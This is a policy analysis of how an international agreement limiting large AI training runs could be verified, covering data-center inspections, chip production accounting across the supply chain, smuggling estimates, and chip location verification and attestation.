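Once inspectors leave, their count of the chips is reliable only if something shows that the chips have not been moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for the same purpose at nuclear sites. It also checks the design of new plants and visits them during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same with data centers. These existing methods would work for chips with little change.

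Unlike cameras and seals, the network taps and analog sensors among Baker and colleagues' six layers could reveal what the chips are computing. Operators could add these taps and sensors to hardware already in place.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between servers, between racks or, in the strongest version, between individual chips. During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results. If an operator declares that it spent a month answering customers' questions, but the recorded traffic does not fit that work, inspectors know something is wrong. The tap is useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key. Tapping every link between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of which sits in the same package as the chip.

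A power meter records how much electricity the chips draw, and similar sensors can record temperature or electromagnetic signals. These readings show roughly how much computing took place. Chips that use more power or time than their declared work needs may also be doing something else. Metering every chip would require millions of meters, while metering each rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

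A meter cannot show whether the declared work is real, so the inspectors would also have to repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on computers that both sides trust. The inspectorate would supply and run these computers, while the host would control the room around them and search people as they leave. One of Harack and colleagues' schemes likewise combines simple monitoring hardware in the data centers with a separate data center that both sides have verified.

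Hosts will suspect that a foreign device in their data center is there for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that all sides use the same simple, published design. The host could scan every device, take a random sample apart, keep the devices off the internet, and cap the amount of data that leaves the building, in the extreme case to a single yes or no. The inspectorate will worry that the host might interfere with the devices, so it would put them in enclosures that show tampering and open some of them on later visits.

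Much of the technology needed for these inspections does not exist yet. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had a complete method for proving from network traffic that a cluster had run only its declared work, or for predicting precisely how much power a given piece of work should take. Engineers still had to design suitable taps, meters and tamper-proof enclosures, and build the trusted computers. Baker and colleagues list only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the main line of work on such devices, which might have to monitor millions of chips.

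Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder measure that might be ready sooner, in which inspectors limit the cables connecting groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal connections but have only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to customers but too slow for joining other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need regular access to the building to make sure that nobody had added cables. The limit works only as long as large-scale training needs much more communication than serving customers does. Operators would not accept it in the halls where they train their own models, but it could greatly reduce the number of other chips that need closer inspection.

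### Visits at short notice

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so members also need a way to demand inspections elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to request a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

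Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on this right. A host must open the suspected site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But each inspection also needs the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. That defeats the purpose of the inspections in the cases that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

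No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, even though governments accused each other of violations. A formal challenge is a public accusation, and it embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement should not rely on challenge inspections for what routine inspections could check.

The host can protect secrets during a challenge inspection through what the convention calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to whether a banned chemical is present, and let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms to enter instead of opening all of them. When the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way.

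Some of these rules would carry over well to AI. Choosing rooms at random is another use of the sampling method, and a test that shows only whether a banned chemical is present resembles a monitoring device that reports only yes or no. The host of a chemical plant inspection can be allowed to cover equipment and log off computers because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. That permission would not carry over to a data center, where the computers are the evidence, so an AI agreement would have to specify which machines and records the host may never switch off or hide.

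Rules for challenge inspections would also have to account for how fast digital evidence can disappear. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them into the site. An operator can stop a training run and delete its records in minutes, so even the 24 hours in MIRI's draft would be too slow to catch a run in progress. Moving thousands of chips past observers at the gate is much harder. Challenge inspections are therefore much better at finding hidden chips than at establishing what they were used for.

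The number of visits is also a political problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 it asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection.

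As Daley notes, neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. A rough calculation shows how much the number of visits could matter for AI. Suppose a state has split a forbidden run among 60 hidden halls, each with 5,000 chips, and 1,000 buildings in the country could plausibly contain one. If inspectors choose buildings at random, three visits a year have a 17% chance of finding a hall, seven have a 35% chance, and MIRI's twenty have a 71% chance. Good intelligence would improve these odds considerably. Splitting a run among many halls is also risky for the state, because inspectors need to find only one.

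The most likely outcome for AI may be a partial agreement like the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not cover underground tests. If governments cannot agree on visits to undeclared sites, they could still sign an agreement that covers only data centers large enough to see from space. That would be worth having, but it would not cover small sites.

Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem. Improved analysis lets inspectors detect more from the same records, but also infer more about the host's secrets. The host then has reason to hand over less, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the resulting uncertainty to demand still more intrusive checks. Devices that report only a yes or no are meant to break this cycle, but they will succeed only if the host believes that they report nothing else.

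### Whole data centers or only AI chips

Inspectors could monitor every large data center or only AI chips, wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart, who prefer to track chips, cite a 2024 estimate by Goldman Sachs that more than 80% of data-center power went to uses other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, because companies have added so much AI capacity, but inspectors would still visit many buildings with no AI chips if the agreement covered every data center above 5 megawatts. Some of those buildings house governments' classified networks, and a state might reject the whole agreement to keep foreigners out of them.

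Small hidden clusters are expected to become harder to spot, because the amount of computing chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, computing that takes 6 megawatts today would take only about 2.3 megawatts in two years.

The case for monitoring buildings is that most chips now in use have no built-in way to report their location, so someone has to find them. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show how it is used, and the taps and meters have to be installed where the chips run. Scher and Thiergart accept this argument and conclude that an agreement should provide for monitoring both buildings and chips, with the emphasis on chips.

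Accounting for chips helps most with classified sites. A government that refuses entry to a military data center has to prove some other way that it contains no AI chips. If inspectors can account for nearly every chip ever delivered to that country at other sites, too few remain for the closed building to matter. This requires very good records. Around a million H100-equivalents worldwide may prove impossible to trace, so a closed building with a large power supply will remain suspicious.

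### Military tenants and foreign owners

Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI, so some closed buildings will contain AI chips. Scher and colleagues would give sensitive sites a lighter inspection regime, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners, and they admit that other members may find this unfair. The 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles offers a model. For years, American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of designated missile plants, where they could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them without entering the plant. Inspectors at the fence of a military data center could check that no undeclared chips go in and measure its power supply. They could not establish what its chips were training, so the other members would have to accept more doubt there than elsewhere. Governments can reduce the problem by keeping commercial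 AI chips out of military sites.

A host's domestic law can also limit the inspections it agreed to by treaty. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If every host kept such an exception for AI, the right to inspect would be weakest at the sites that rivals worry about.

Foreign ownership raises different difficulties, which are clearest in the Gulf projects. Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it with chips that need American export licenses. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, one gigawatt would supply almost 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly three forbidden runs in 90 days. The Emirati government controls entry to the site, and the American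 companies hold the records of what the chips do. The American government can attach conditions to the chips, but that does not give China access.

If inspectors found a violation there, each government could blame the other. MIRI's draft makes every member responsible for what happens within its jurisdiction, so the Emirates would be responsible for the use of computers whose records they do not hold, and the United States would presumably be responsible for its companies. Baker and colleagues suggest assigning blame through a duty to report. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international inspectorate does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the user of the chips, but if it stays silent, it shares the blame. This is fair to the host only if its own officials have a right to see the operator's logs, which the operator's contract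 may not give them.

Operators promise their customers confidentiality, so a host that later admitted inspectors could face claims for breach of contract. Because inspection terms are easier to include in a new contract than to add to an existing one, hosts that expect an agreement could already require them in new contracts. They could also pass laws that override confidentiality clauses only for inspections.

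A host may also be willing to admit inspectors without signing the agreement. Taiwan is not a recognized party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A Gulf state could make a similar arrangement with the inspectorate and the operator's home government. The state would let inspectors into the data centers on its soil without accepting the agreement's limits on models its own companies might train elsewhere.

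## Chip production records and the countries in the supply chain

Inspectors can count the chips in the buildings they know about, but they need factory production records to learn whether any chips are missing. The number of chips ever made, minus the number scrapped, should equal the number inspectors can locate. This comparison, called chip accounting, is the main way to answer the verifier's fourth question, whether a state is hiding data centers or chips.

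Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers. Plutonium in a processing plant sticks to the pipes, and inspectors can measure it only to within some error.

### Who holds the records

Each company in the AI chip supply chain records only its own step. A foundry prints circuits on silicon wafers, each holding dozens of dies. A packager mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that leading AI chips need. A server builder installs the finished chips in servers, which then go to a buyer, often through several countries.

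| Record holder | What its records show | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips ordered and sold, by model and first buyer | Buyers' inventories |
| Foundry | Wafers processed and dies that work | The designer's sales |
| Memory maker | HBM stacks sold, by customer | The number of chips packaged |
| Packager | Finished chips and rejects | The foundry's count of working dies |
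| Server builder | Chips in each server, and who bought it | The designer's deliveries |
| Customs office | Value of goods crossing the border | The other country's customs figures |
| Buyer | Chips installed, resold or broken | The seller's records |

Suppose TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes almost all AI chips, processes 10,000 wafers for a chip like Nvidia's Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, a Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A standard wafer holds about 65 of these dies, so 10,000 wafers hold about 650,000. Some dies always have defects, so the foundry could hide 65,000 working dies, enough for 32,500 chips, by reporting that 60% work when 70% do. Each chip has the compute of about 2.5 H100s, so together they would match the compute of Huawei's site at Horinger.

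An outsider would struggle to disprove the 60%, because yields vary and foundries keep them secret. But the hidden chips also need 260,000 stacks of memory, which the memory makers would have on their books. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, so its packaging records add little independent evidence. The memory records do, because a cheat would need both the foundry and a memory maker to lie, and their lies would have to match. (A packager could still write off good chips as failures, memory included, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction of the rejects.)

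Comparing customs figures from two countries can similarly expose discrepancies, such as the mismatch Epoch AI found over Malaysian servers. But customs records usually show the value of goods, so they can reveal a problem without showing which chips went where.

An order too large for the buyer's premises can also be a sign of smuggling. American prosecutors allege that the front company in the Super Micro smuggling case could not have stored or used the number of servers it was buying. Comparing its orders with its floor space and electricity supply might have exposed it early.

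Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's catalog of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which could perform 10^27 operations in under nine months. The GPUs may be in a warehouse, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Chip accounting can only show that an inspection is needed.

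Resale makes this harder, because the designer may know only the first buyer. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. The report, which is about American export controls, suggests the American export control office, the chip designers or a trusted third party for this role. Under an international agreement, China would be very unlikely to accept the export control office, so a body that both sides trust would have to keep the register.

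### How accurate the count must be

A 1% discrepancy in chip records could conceal the training of a forbidden model, though it might be acceptable in an audit of ordinary goods. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were missing, those 200,000 would be enough to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 145 days.

The larger the stock of chips, the more accurate the count must be. If the world now has 50 million units, 1% is 500,000, enough to complete the same run in 58 days. To make any such run take at least a year, a verifier would have to keep the missing chips below about 80,000, or 0.16% of the total. Only the companies' own records could be that accurate. Public estimates are far too imprecise. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, the true figure for the end of 2025 might be anywhere between 13 and 30 million.

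Missing chips matter less if they are scattered. When a thousand small firms lose paperwork, nobody can use the missing chips together, but a state that diverts chips on purpose will gather them or at least connect them. The records look the same in both cases, so inspectors would have to trace a sample of the missing serial numbers to tell whether chips were diverted.

A state could also build a hidden stock from scrapped chips. If 0.45% of chips fail each year, as in one American fleet, owners of 20 million H100-equivalents would write off 90,000 annually. If a state could collect those chips and most of them still worked, it could finish the forbidden run in about eleven months. That risk justifies MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until somebody certifies its destruction.

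### Chips made before the agreement

The method is weakest for chips sold before any agreement. Companies did not keep records of those sales with verification in mind. Some buyers have since resold their chips or gone out of business, and others were only shell companies.

Inspectors can monitor new chips from the fabrication plant onward, but for existing ones they have to rely on declarations and site visits. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks that must begin early.

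The faster chip sales grow, the more a delay in registration matters. If every factory began registering its chips in January 2027 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, registered chips would make up about 60% of the world's compute by the end of that year. A year's delay would leave all the chips made in 2027 unregistered.

Old chips remain a risk even as new ones are produced, because a forbidden run needs the same number of chips regardless of the size of the world's stock. The risk fades only as old chips fail or become too slow and power-hungry to be worth hiding.

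### Which producers are indispensable

AI chip production depends on very few companies, so the verifier has few sets of records to inspect. But if even one company refused to share its records, the chip count could be unreliable.

TSMC is clearly an indispensable party, because only the foundry knows how many working dies left its plants and for which customer. Chip designers' sales records would not be enough. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, although American rules were meant to keep such parts from Huawei. A count of Nvidia's or Google's chips would not have included those dies.

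The memory makers' records are the best check on TSMC's. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) outside China. If one of them stayed out of the agreement, a cheater could buy memory from it, so all three must take part. The South Korean government must too, because it can order SK Hynix and Samsung to cooperate.

ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Its records show where a modern plant could be, but not how many AI chips exist. Each machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from ASML's engineers, so a secret plant using them is very unlikely, and ASML could rule one out with more confidence than anyone else. ASML also makes an older kind of lithography machine, as does Nikon of Japan. China has many of these and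 uses them to make AI chips as well as chips for phones and other products, so their sales give only a loose upper limit on AI chip production.

Japanese companies supply silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and much of the equipment that coats the wafers with them. A plant that buys more of these supplies than its declared output requires may be making undeclared chips. But the same supplies go into every sort of chip, and losses vary from plant to plant, so this check would miss a small diversion. Japan's help is most valuable for ruling out undeclared factories. If TSMC and the memory makers shared their production records, inspectors could probably count AI chips without Japan's help.

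### Taiwan's disputed status

The most important records for chip accounting are in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state. Taiwan has been outside the United Nations since 1971. Beijing claims it as part of China and opposes its membership in organizations reserved for states. An ordinary treaty could therefore leave out Taiwan's government, which has authority over TSMC.

Most of TSMC's production is still in Taiwan, and foreign inspectors cannot enter a factory there without the Taiwanese government's consent. The verifier could try to get production figures without that government's help. Nvidia and other designers could make disclosure a condition of their purchase contracts with TSMC, and American law applies to TSMC's plants in Arizona. But China would have little reason to trust figures that reached it through American companies.

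Two existing arrangements look more promising. The three-way arrangement for nuclear inspections shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan while its status remains unsettled. Taiwan has also belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002, when it joined as a "separate customs territory" weeks after China. That label would suit an agreement on chip accounting, because Taiwan's main duty would be to keep and share records of goods.

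Beijing has a practical reason to accept the use of Taiwanese production records. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and TSMC made nearly all of those chips, so without Taiwan's records China cannot tell whether the American declaration is complete. Beijing might still insist on treating the records as those of a Chinese province, which Taipei would refuse. Taipei also worries that Beijing would learn TSMC's yields and customers. The inspectorate could reduce that risk by passing on only the number of chips of each model, if both governments trusted it to keep the factory data to itself.

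### China's own supply chain

China is building a supply chain that bypasses most of these producers. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes a growing share of the dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to supply HBM. Outsiders have no access to any of these companies' records.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put that year's shipments at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. The two figures are close, which is some evidence that they are accurate, though both may depend on the same industry sources. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Together, those chips could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 33 days.

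Epoch AI reached the 2026 figure by working backward from memory, and its breakdown shows how much an outsider's count depends on foreign parts:

- 750,000 chips use a slower memory, probably from CXMT.
- 430,000 use Samsung HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, along with HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use HBM from CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

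Half of these chips contain no HBM, so the memory check that works for Nvidia's chips would miss them. They use slower memory that is probably close to a type also used in phones and laptops, so its sales are little help in counting AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile this year. After that, Samsung's and TSMC's records will be even less useful for estimating Chinese production. Export controls have slowed China's output, but they have also pushed Huawei toward domestic suppliers, which makes that output harder for outsiders to count.

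At the other end of the supply chain, satellite images can help estimate how many chips a site holds. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. They excluded one of the site's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two, they found four buildings that could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapor above a tower and colored smears where fans were turning suggested that three of the four were running.

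Because the images could not show which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The site would need more than two years to reach the threshold at the bottom of that range and about seven months at the top.

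The estimate uses the sales figures as an input, so it can't be used to check them independently. It also covers only a small part of the total. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had taken about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. The count of China's chips wouldn't come close to balancing until someone located the other 89%, roughly 800,000 chips. No outside party can do that, so counting China's chips requires the participation of Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese memory makers, just as counting America's requires that of TSMC and SK Hynix.

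### Smuggled chips

Even complete Chinese production records would omit the foreign chips that reached China illegally. According to Epoch AI, public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but courts have not yet ruled on most of them, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI used two methods to include undiscovered cases in its estimate. The first scaled up known diversions, assuming that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversions, and gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by what each seems to sell, and gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an overall median of 660,000.

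Other estimates are somewhat lower. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. These figures are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion for the example rule, because even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for a forbidden run in 100 days.

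Buyers' records can reveal some restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were hidden inside much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips are too few to matter for training, but the case suggests that inspectors could find much more if China opened its procurement files.

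China would have an obvious reason not to declare smuggled chips, since doing so would expose the people and companies that supplied them to possible American prosecution. An agreement would probably need an amnesty, under which owners could register any chip by a certain date without saying how they got it, and the United States would promise not to use the register to enforce its export controls. American politicians would find that hard to accept. But without an amnesty, several hundred thousand chips that the verifier needs to find would probably stay undeclared.

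### Could Pax Silica do the accounting?

Many of the producing countries already meet in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the declaration non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policies in it.

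A smaller group of countries went further on November 15, 2026, with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The supply-chain group would be the natural place to share production records, but the published accounts report no commitment by any government to share them.

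Pax Silica's members could count high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because they include South Korea and the United States, home to all three main HBM makers outside China. They also include Japan, the most important supplier of materials. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, so the group could not count dies or trace lithography machines. Asia Times reports that Taiwan attended the launch as a special guest, and the Netherlands took part in the initial discussions (Fortune, 2025). The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

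The initiative's closest equivalent to chip accounting is a planned pilot in Panama called the Silicon Highway. It would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious shipments, and use cryptography to confirm what shipments contain. The State Department offered up to $50 million and closed applications in August, but as of November 17 Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a recipient or a start date. If the software works, it could be useful on the Southeast Asian routes that AI chip smugglers are known to use.

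The larger obstacle is the group's purpose. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but its language on economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorized technology transfers is aimed at risks from China. Alsaidi (2026), in *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*, adds that Pax Silica aims to coordinate export controls. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of forming an exclusive circle to blockade the AI supply chain. China would not give its production records to such a group, or trust the group's count of the chips America has.

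The members could still put their own records in order by agreeing on common serial numbers, requiring memory makers and server builders to report sales in the same format, and bringing in Taiwan and the Netherlands. This would help them enforce export controls, so they have a reason to start before there is any agreement with China. The finished register could later serve as their side's declaration, and China could submit its own for Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. Each side would then need a way to check the other's records at the factories.

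## Chip designers and monitoring built into the hardware

A factory register can list every chip a country received, but it goes out of date when somebody moves the chips, and it does not record what they compute. The chips could supply much of the missing evidence by sending signed messages about their location and work, but this depends on their designers. Nvidia, Google and Huawei leave most manufacturing to foundries, but each controls how its chips identify themselves and which software they accept.

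### What only the designer can supply

The most important thing a designer has is a way to recognize genuine chips. Recent AI chips can contain a secret number, called a private key, that they use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature without being able to forge one. The designer knows which public keys belong to real chips. Without that information, a verifier could not tell whether a message came from an Nvidia chip or a laptop.

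The designer also signs the firmware, the basic software that runs a chip. Chips with secure boot will not start with firmware that lacks this signature, so only the designer can add a monitoring function to chips already in use. Inspectors who wanted to cut a chip open and look for hidden circuits would need the design files for comparison. TSMC could help with that, because it has the layouts it prints, but it cannot sign firmware or put better security features into the next generation of chips.

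Some chip designers would themselves be under inspection. Google trains its own models on TPUs in its own data centers, and Huawei owns the Ascend chips at Horinger. Unless someone else has checked the key and the firmware, a signed message from one of these chips is only as reliable as the company that issued the key.

### Timing a reply

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer:

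1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back at once.
3. The server checks the signature and notes the time that has passed.

The number has to be random so that nobody can record an old reply and play it back. The delay then limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so they cover at most 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, and the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away. A careful verifier would allow for a greater distance, because a state that wanted to cheat could use radio or laser signals for part of the route, and these travel through air or space at nearly 300 km per millisecond.

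| Round trip | Greatest distance through fiber | Greatest distance at 300 km per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km | 48 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

An operator in Johor Bahru might have to show that its chips have not gone to China. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km away. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 1 millisecond after sending a challenge, the chip is within 150 km, even assuming the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler could move the chip to Hainan and leave a relay in Johor Bahru, but the relay could not sign for the chip. It would have to forward each challenge to Hainan and wait for the reply, which would take at least 12 milliseconds by any route and 19 by fiber.

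An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark in Singapore, and therefore far from Hainan. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far from the landmark, because heavy network traffic or a slow server might stretch an honest reply from Johor Bahru to 25 milliseconds, which is too slow to rule out Hainan. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but if every reply is slow, the verifier still does not know where the chip is.

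Response timing also cannot show that a closed military building contains no AI chips, because a chip inside might not respond. It can only help account for chips that respond from elsewhere.

Small timing errors also make the result less precise. Every tenth of a millisecond that the verifier cannot explain adds 10 km to the distance limit in fiber. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. A verifier could distinguish Malaysia from China at that accuracy, but not Johor Bahru in Malaysia from Singapore, just across a narrow strait. An inspectorate would need to know which of those two governments to ask for entry.

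The weakest point is the chip's signing key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A cheap device in Johor Bahru could then sign on time while the chip works elsewhere. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips. But the tests were small, and a verifier would have to recognize millions of chips, whose owners might try to make one chip pass for another.

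### Pings or inspectors

CSET has made the most thorough public assessment of these methods, for use in American export controls. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the approach to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timed pings. It required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed pings and physical inspections met all four requirements, and the others were not secure enough.

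The CSET team then compared inspections with pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though this result depends on the range of assumptions the team tried. CSET calls the cost of a ping system feasible but "non-trivial", and thinks public debate has paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

CSET would therefore use both methods, with pings covering the whole fleet to produce leads and a small number of inspectors following them up. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest starting with delay checks, then doing a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. They note that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

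CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the American export control office, operate the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. This would avoid conflicts of interest, since Nvidia would otherwise be checking on its own customers. CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which the government could impose whichever worked best.

The same technology would have to meet a higher standard under a treaty than under export controls. Export control officers want to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, so a system is useful to them if it catches some rings or makes smugglers spend money on evasion. The verifier of the example rule has to show that no large quantity of chips is missing, and even 1% of the world's chips could be enough for a forbidden run. If that many stopped responding, some would be broken or in storage, and inspectors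 could only find out which by visiting. A treaty would probably need many more inspectors than CSET has in mind for export controls.

Location data also doesn't show who is using a chip. A critic of chip tracking, writing for Tech Policy Press, notes that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and the location signal would be the same in both cases. The critic also argues that tracking is infeasible at scale. That is harder to accept now that Nvidia sells a working tool, but the objection about users still holds.

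### From location to workload

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its software or the work it has done. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the firmware even slightly. It signs this fingerprint together with a random number from the verifier. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data, often as part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that shields data from the machine's owner while the chip is processing it.

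A firmware check shows that the chip is genuine and is running known software, but not what the chip is training. To show that, the approved software would have to record each job, with fingerprints of the code, data and model weights, and the chip would have to sign the record.

Such records could help with three of the verifier's four questions. An operator running 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak rate can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the signed records of declared work add up to 2 × 10^26, about a third of the capacity is unexplained, and the operator has to show that the chips were idle. Fingerprints of weights could also confirm that the model serving customers is the one that passed the joint evaluation. The records would not help with the fourth question, about hidden chips, because an operator can keep a hidden chip offline.

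If the software compared only fingerprints of the weights, a developer could easily cheat on the records by training one model in eleven jobs of 10^26 operations each and declaring eleven separate models. The verifier would look for jobs whose starting weights match the final weights of an earlier job, but a tiny change to the weights between jobs would give them a new fingerprint. The software would therefore have to compare the models themselves.

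Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other technique for checking declared work. But they say nobody has yet built a way to confirm what code is running, and where the model and the data are, when the operator is trying to disguise them. They say engineers also still need to produce well-tested, open designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and protection against tampering, which chip companies would then have to adopt.

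*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that the protections may have to withstand physical attack by a state. Such attacks could be much stronger than those commercial security usually faces, because a state that owns the chips can take thousands of them apart in a laboratory until it finds a method that works. The paper also warns that owners' secrets could leak and that one mechanism would have to fit many different chips and networks.

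### FlexHEG and the chips already in use

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move much of the checking out of the AI chip and into a device next to it. Baker and colleagues class them with the network taps that inspectors might leave in a data center. They are called flexible because members could load new rules later, for instance after lowering the training threshold. Some versions would also block work that breaks a rule.

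Under the example rule, the devices could count the operations used to train each model and report when the total neared 10^27. Each device would monitor only its own chip's traffic, so the devices would have to combine their counts, including across sites if a developer split the training run between them. This depends on methods for interpreting network traffic that engineers have not finished developing.

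Outside devices are attractive because they can be simpler than an AI chip and can work with chips already sold. Baker and colleagues expect some AI chips to be too insecure for on-chip verification, so members would have to replace them. Operators could fit some taps to those chips instead of replacing them.

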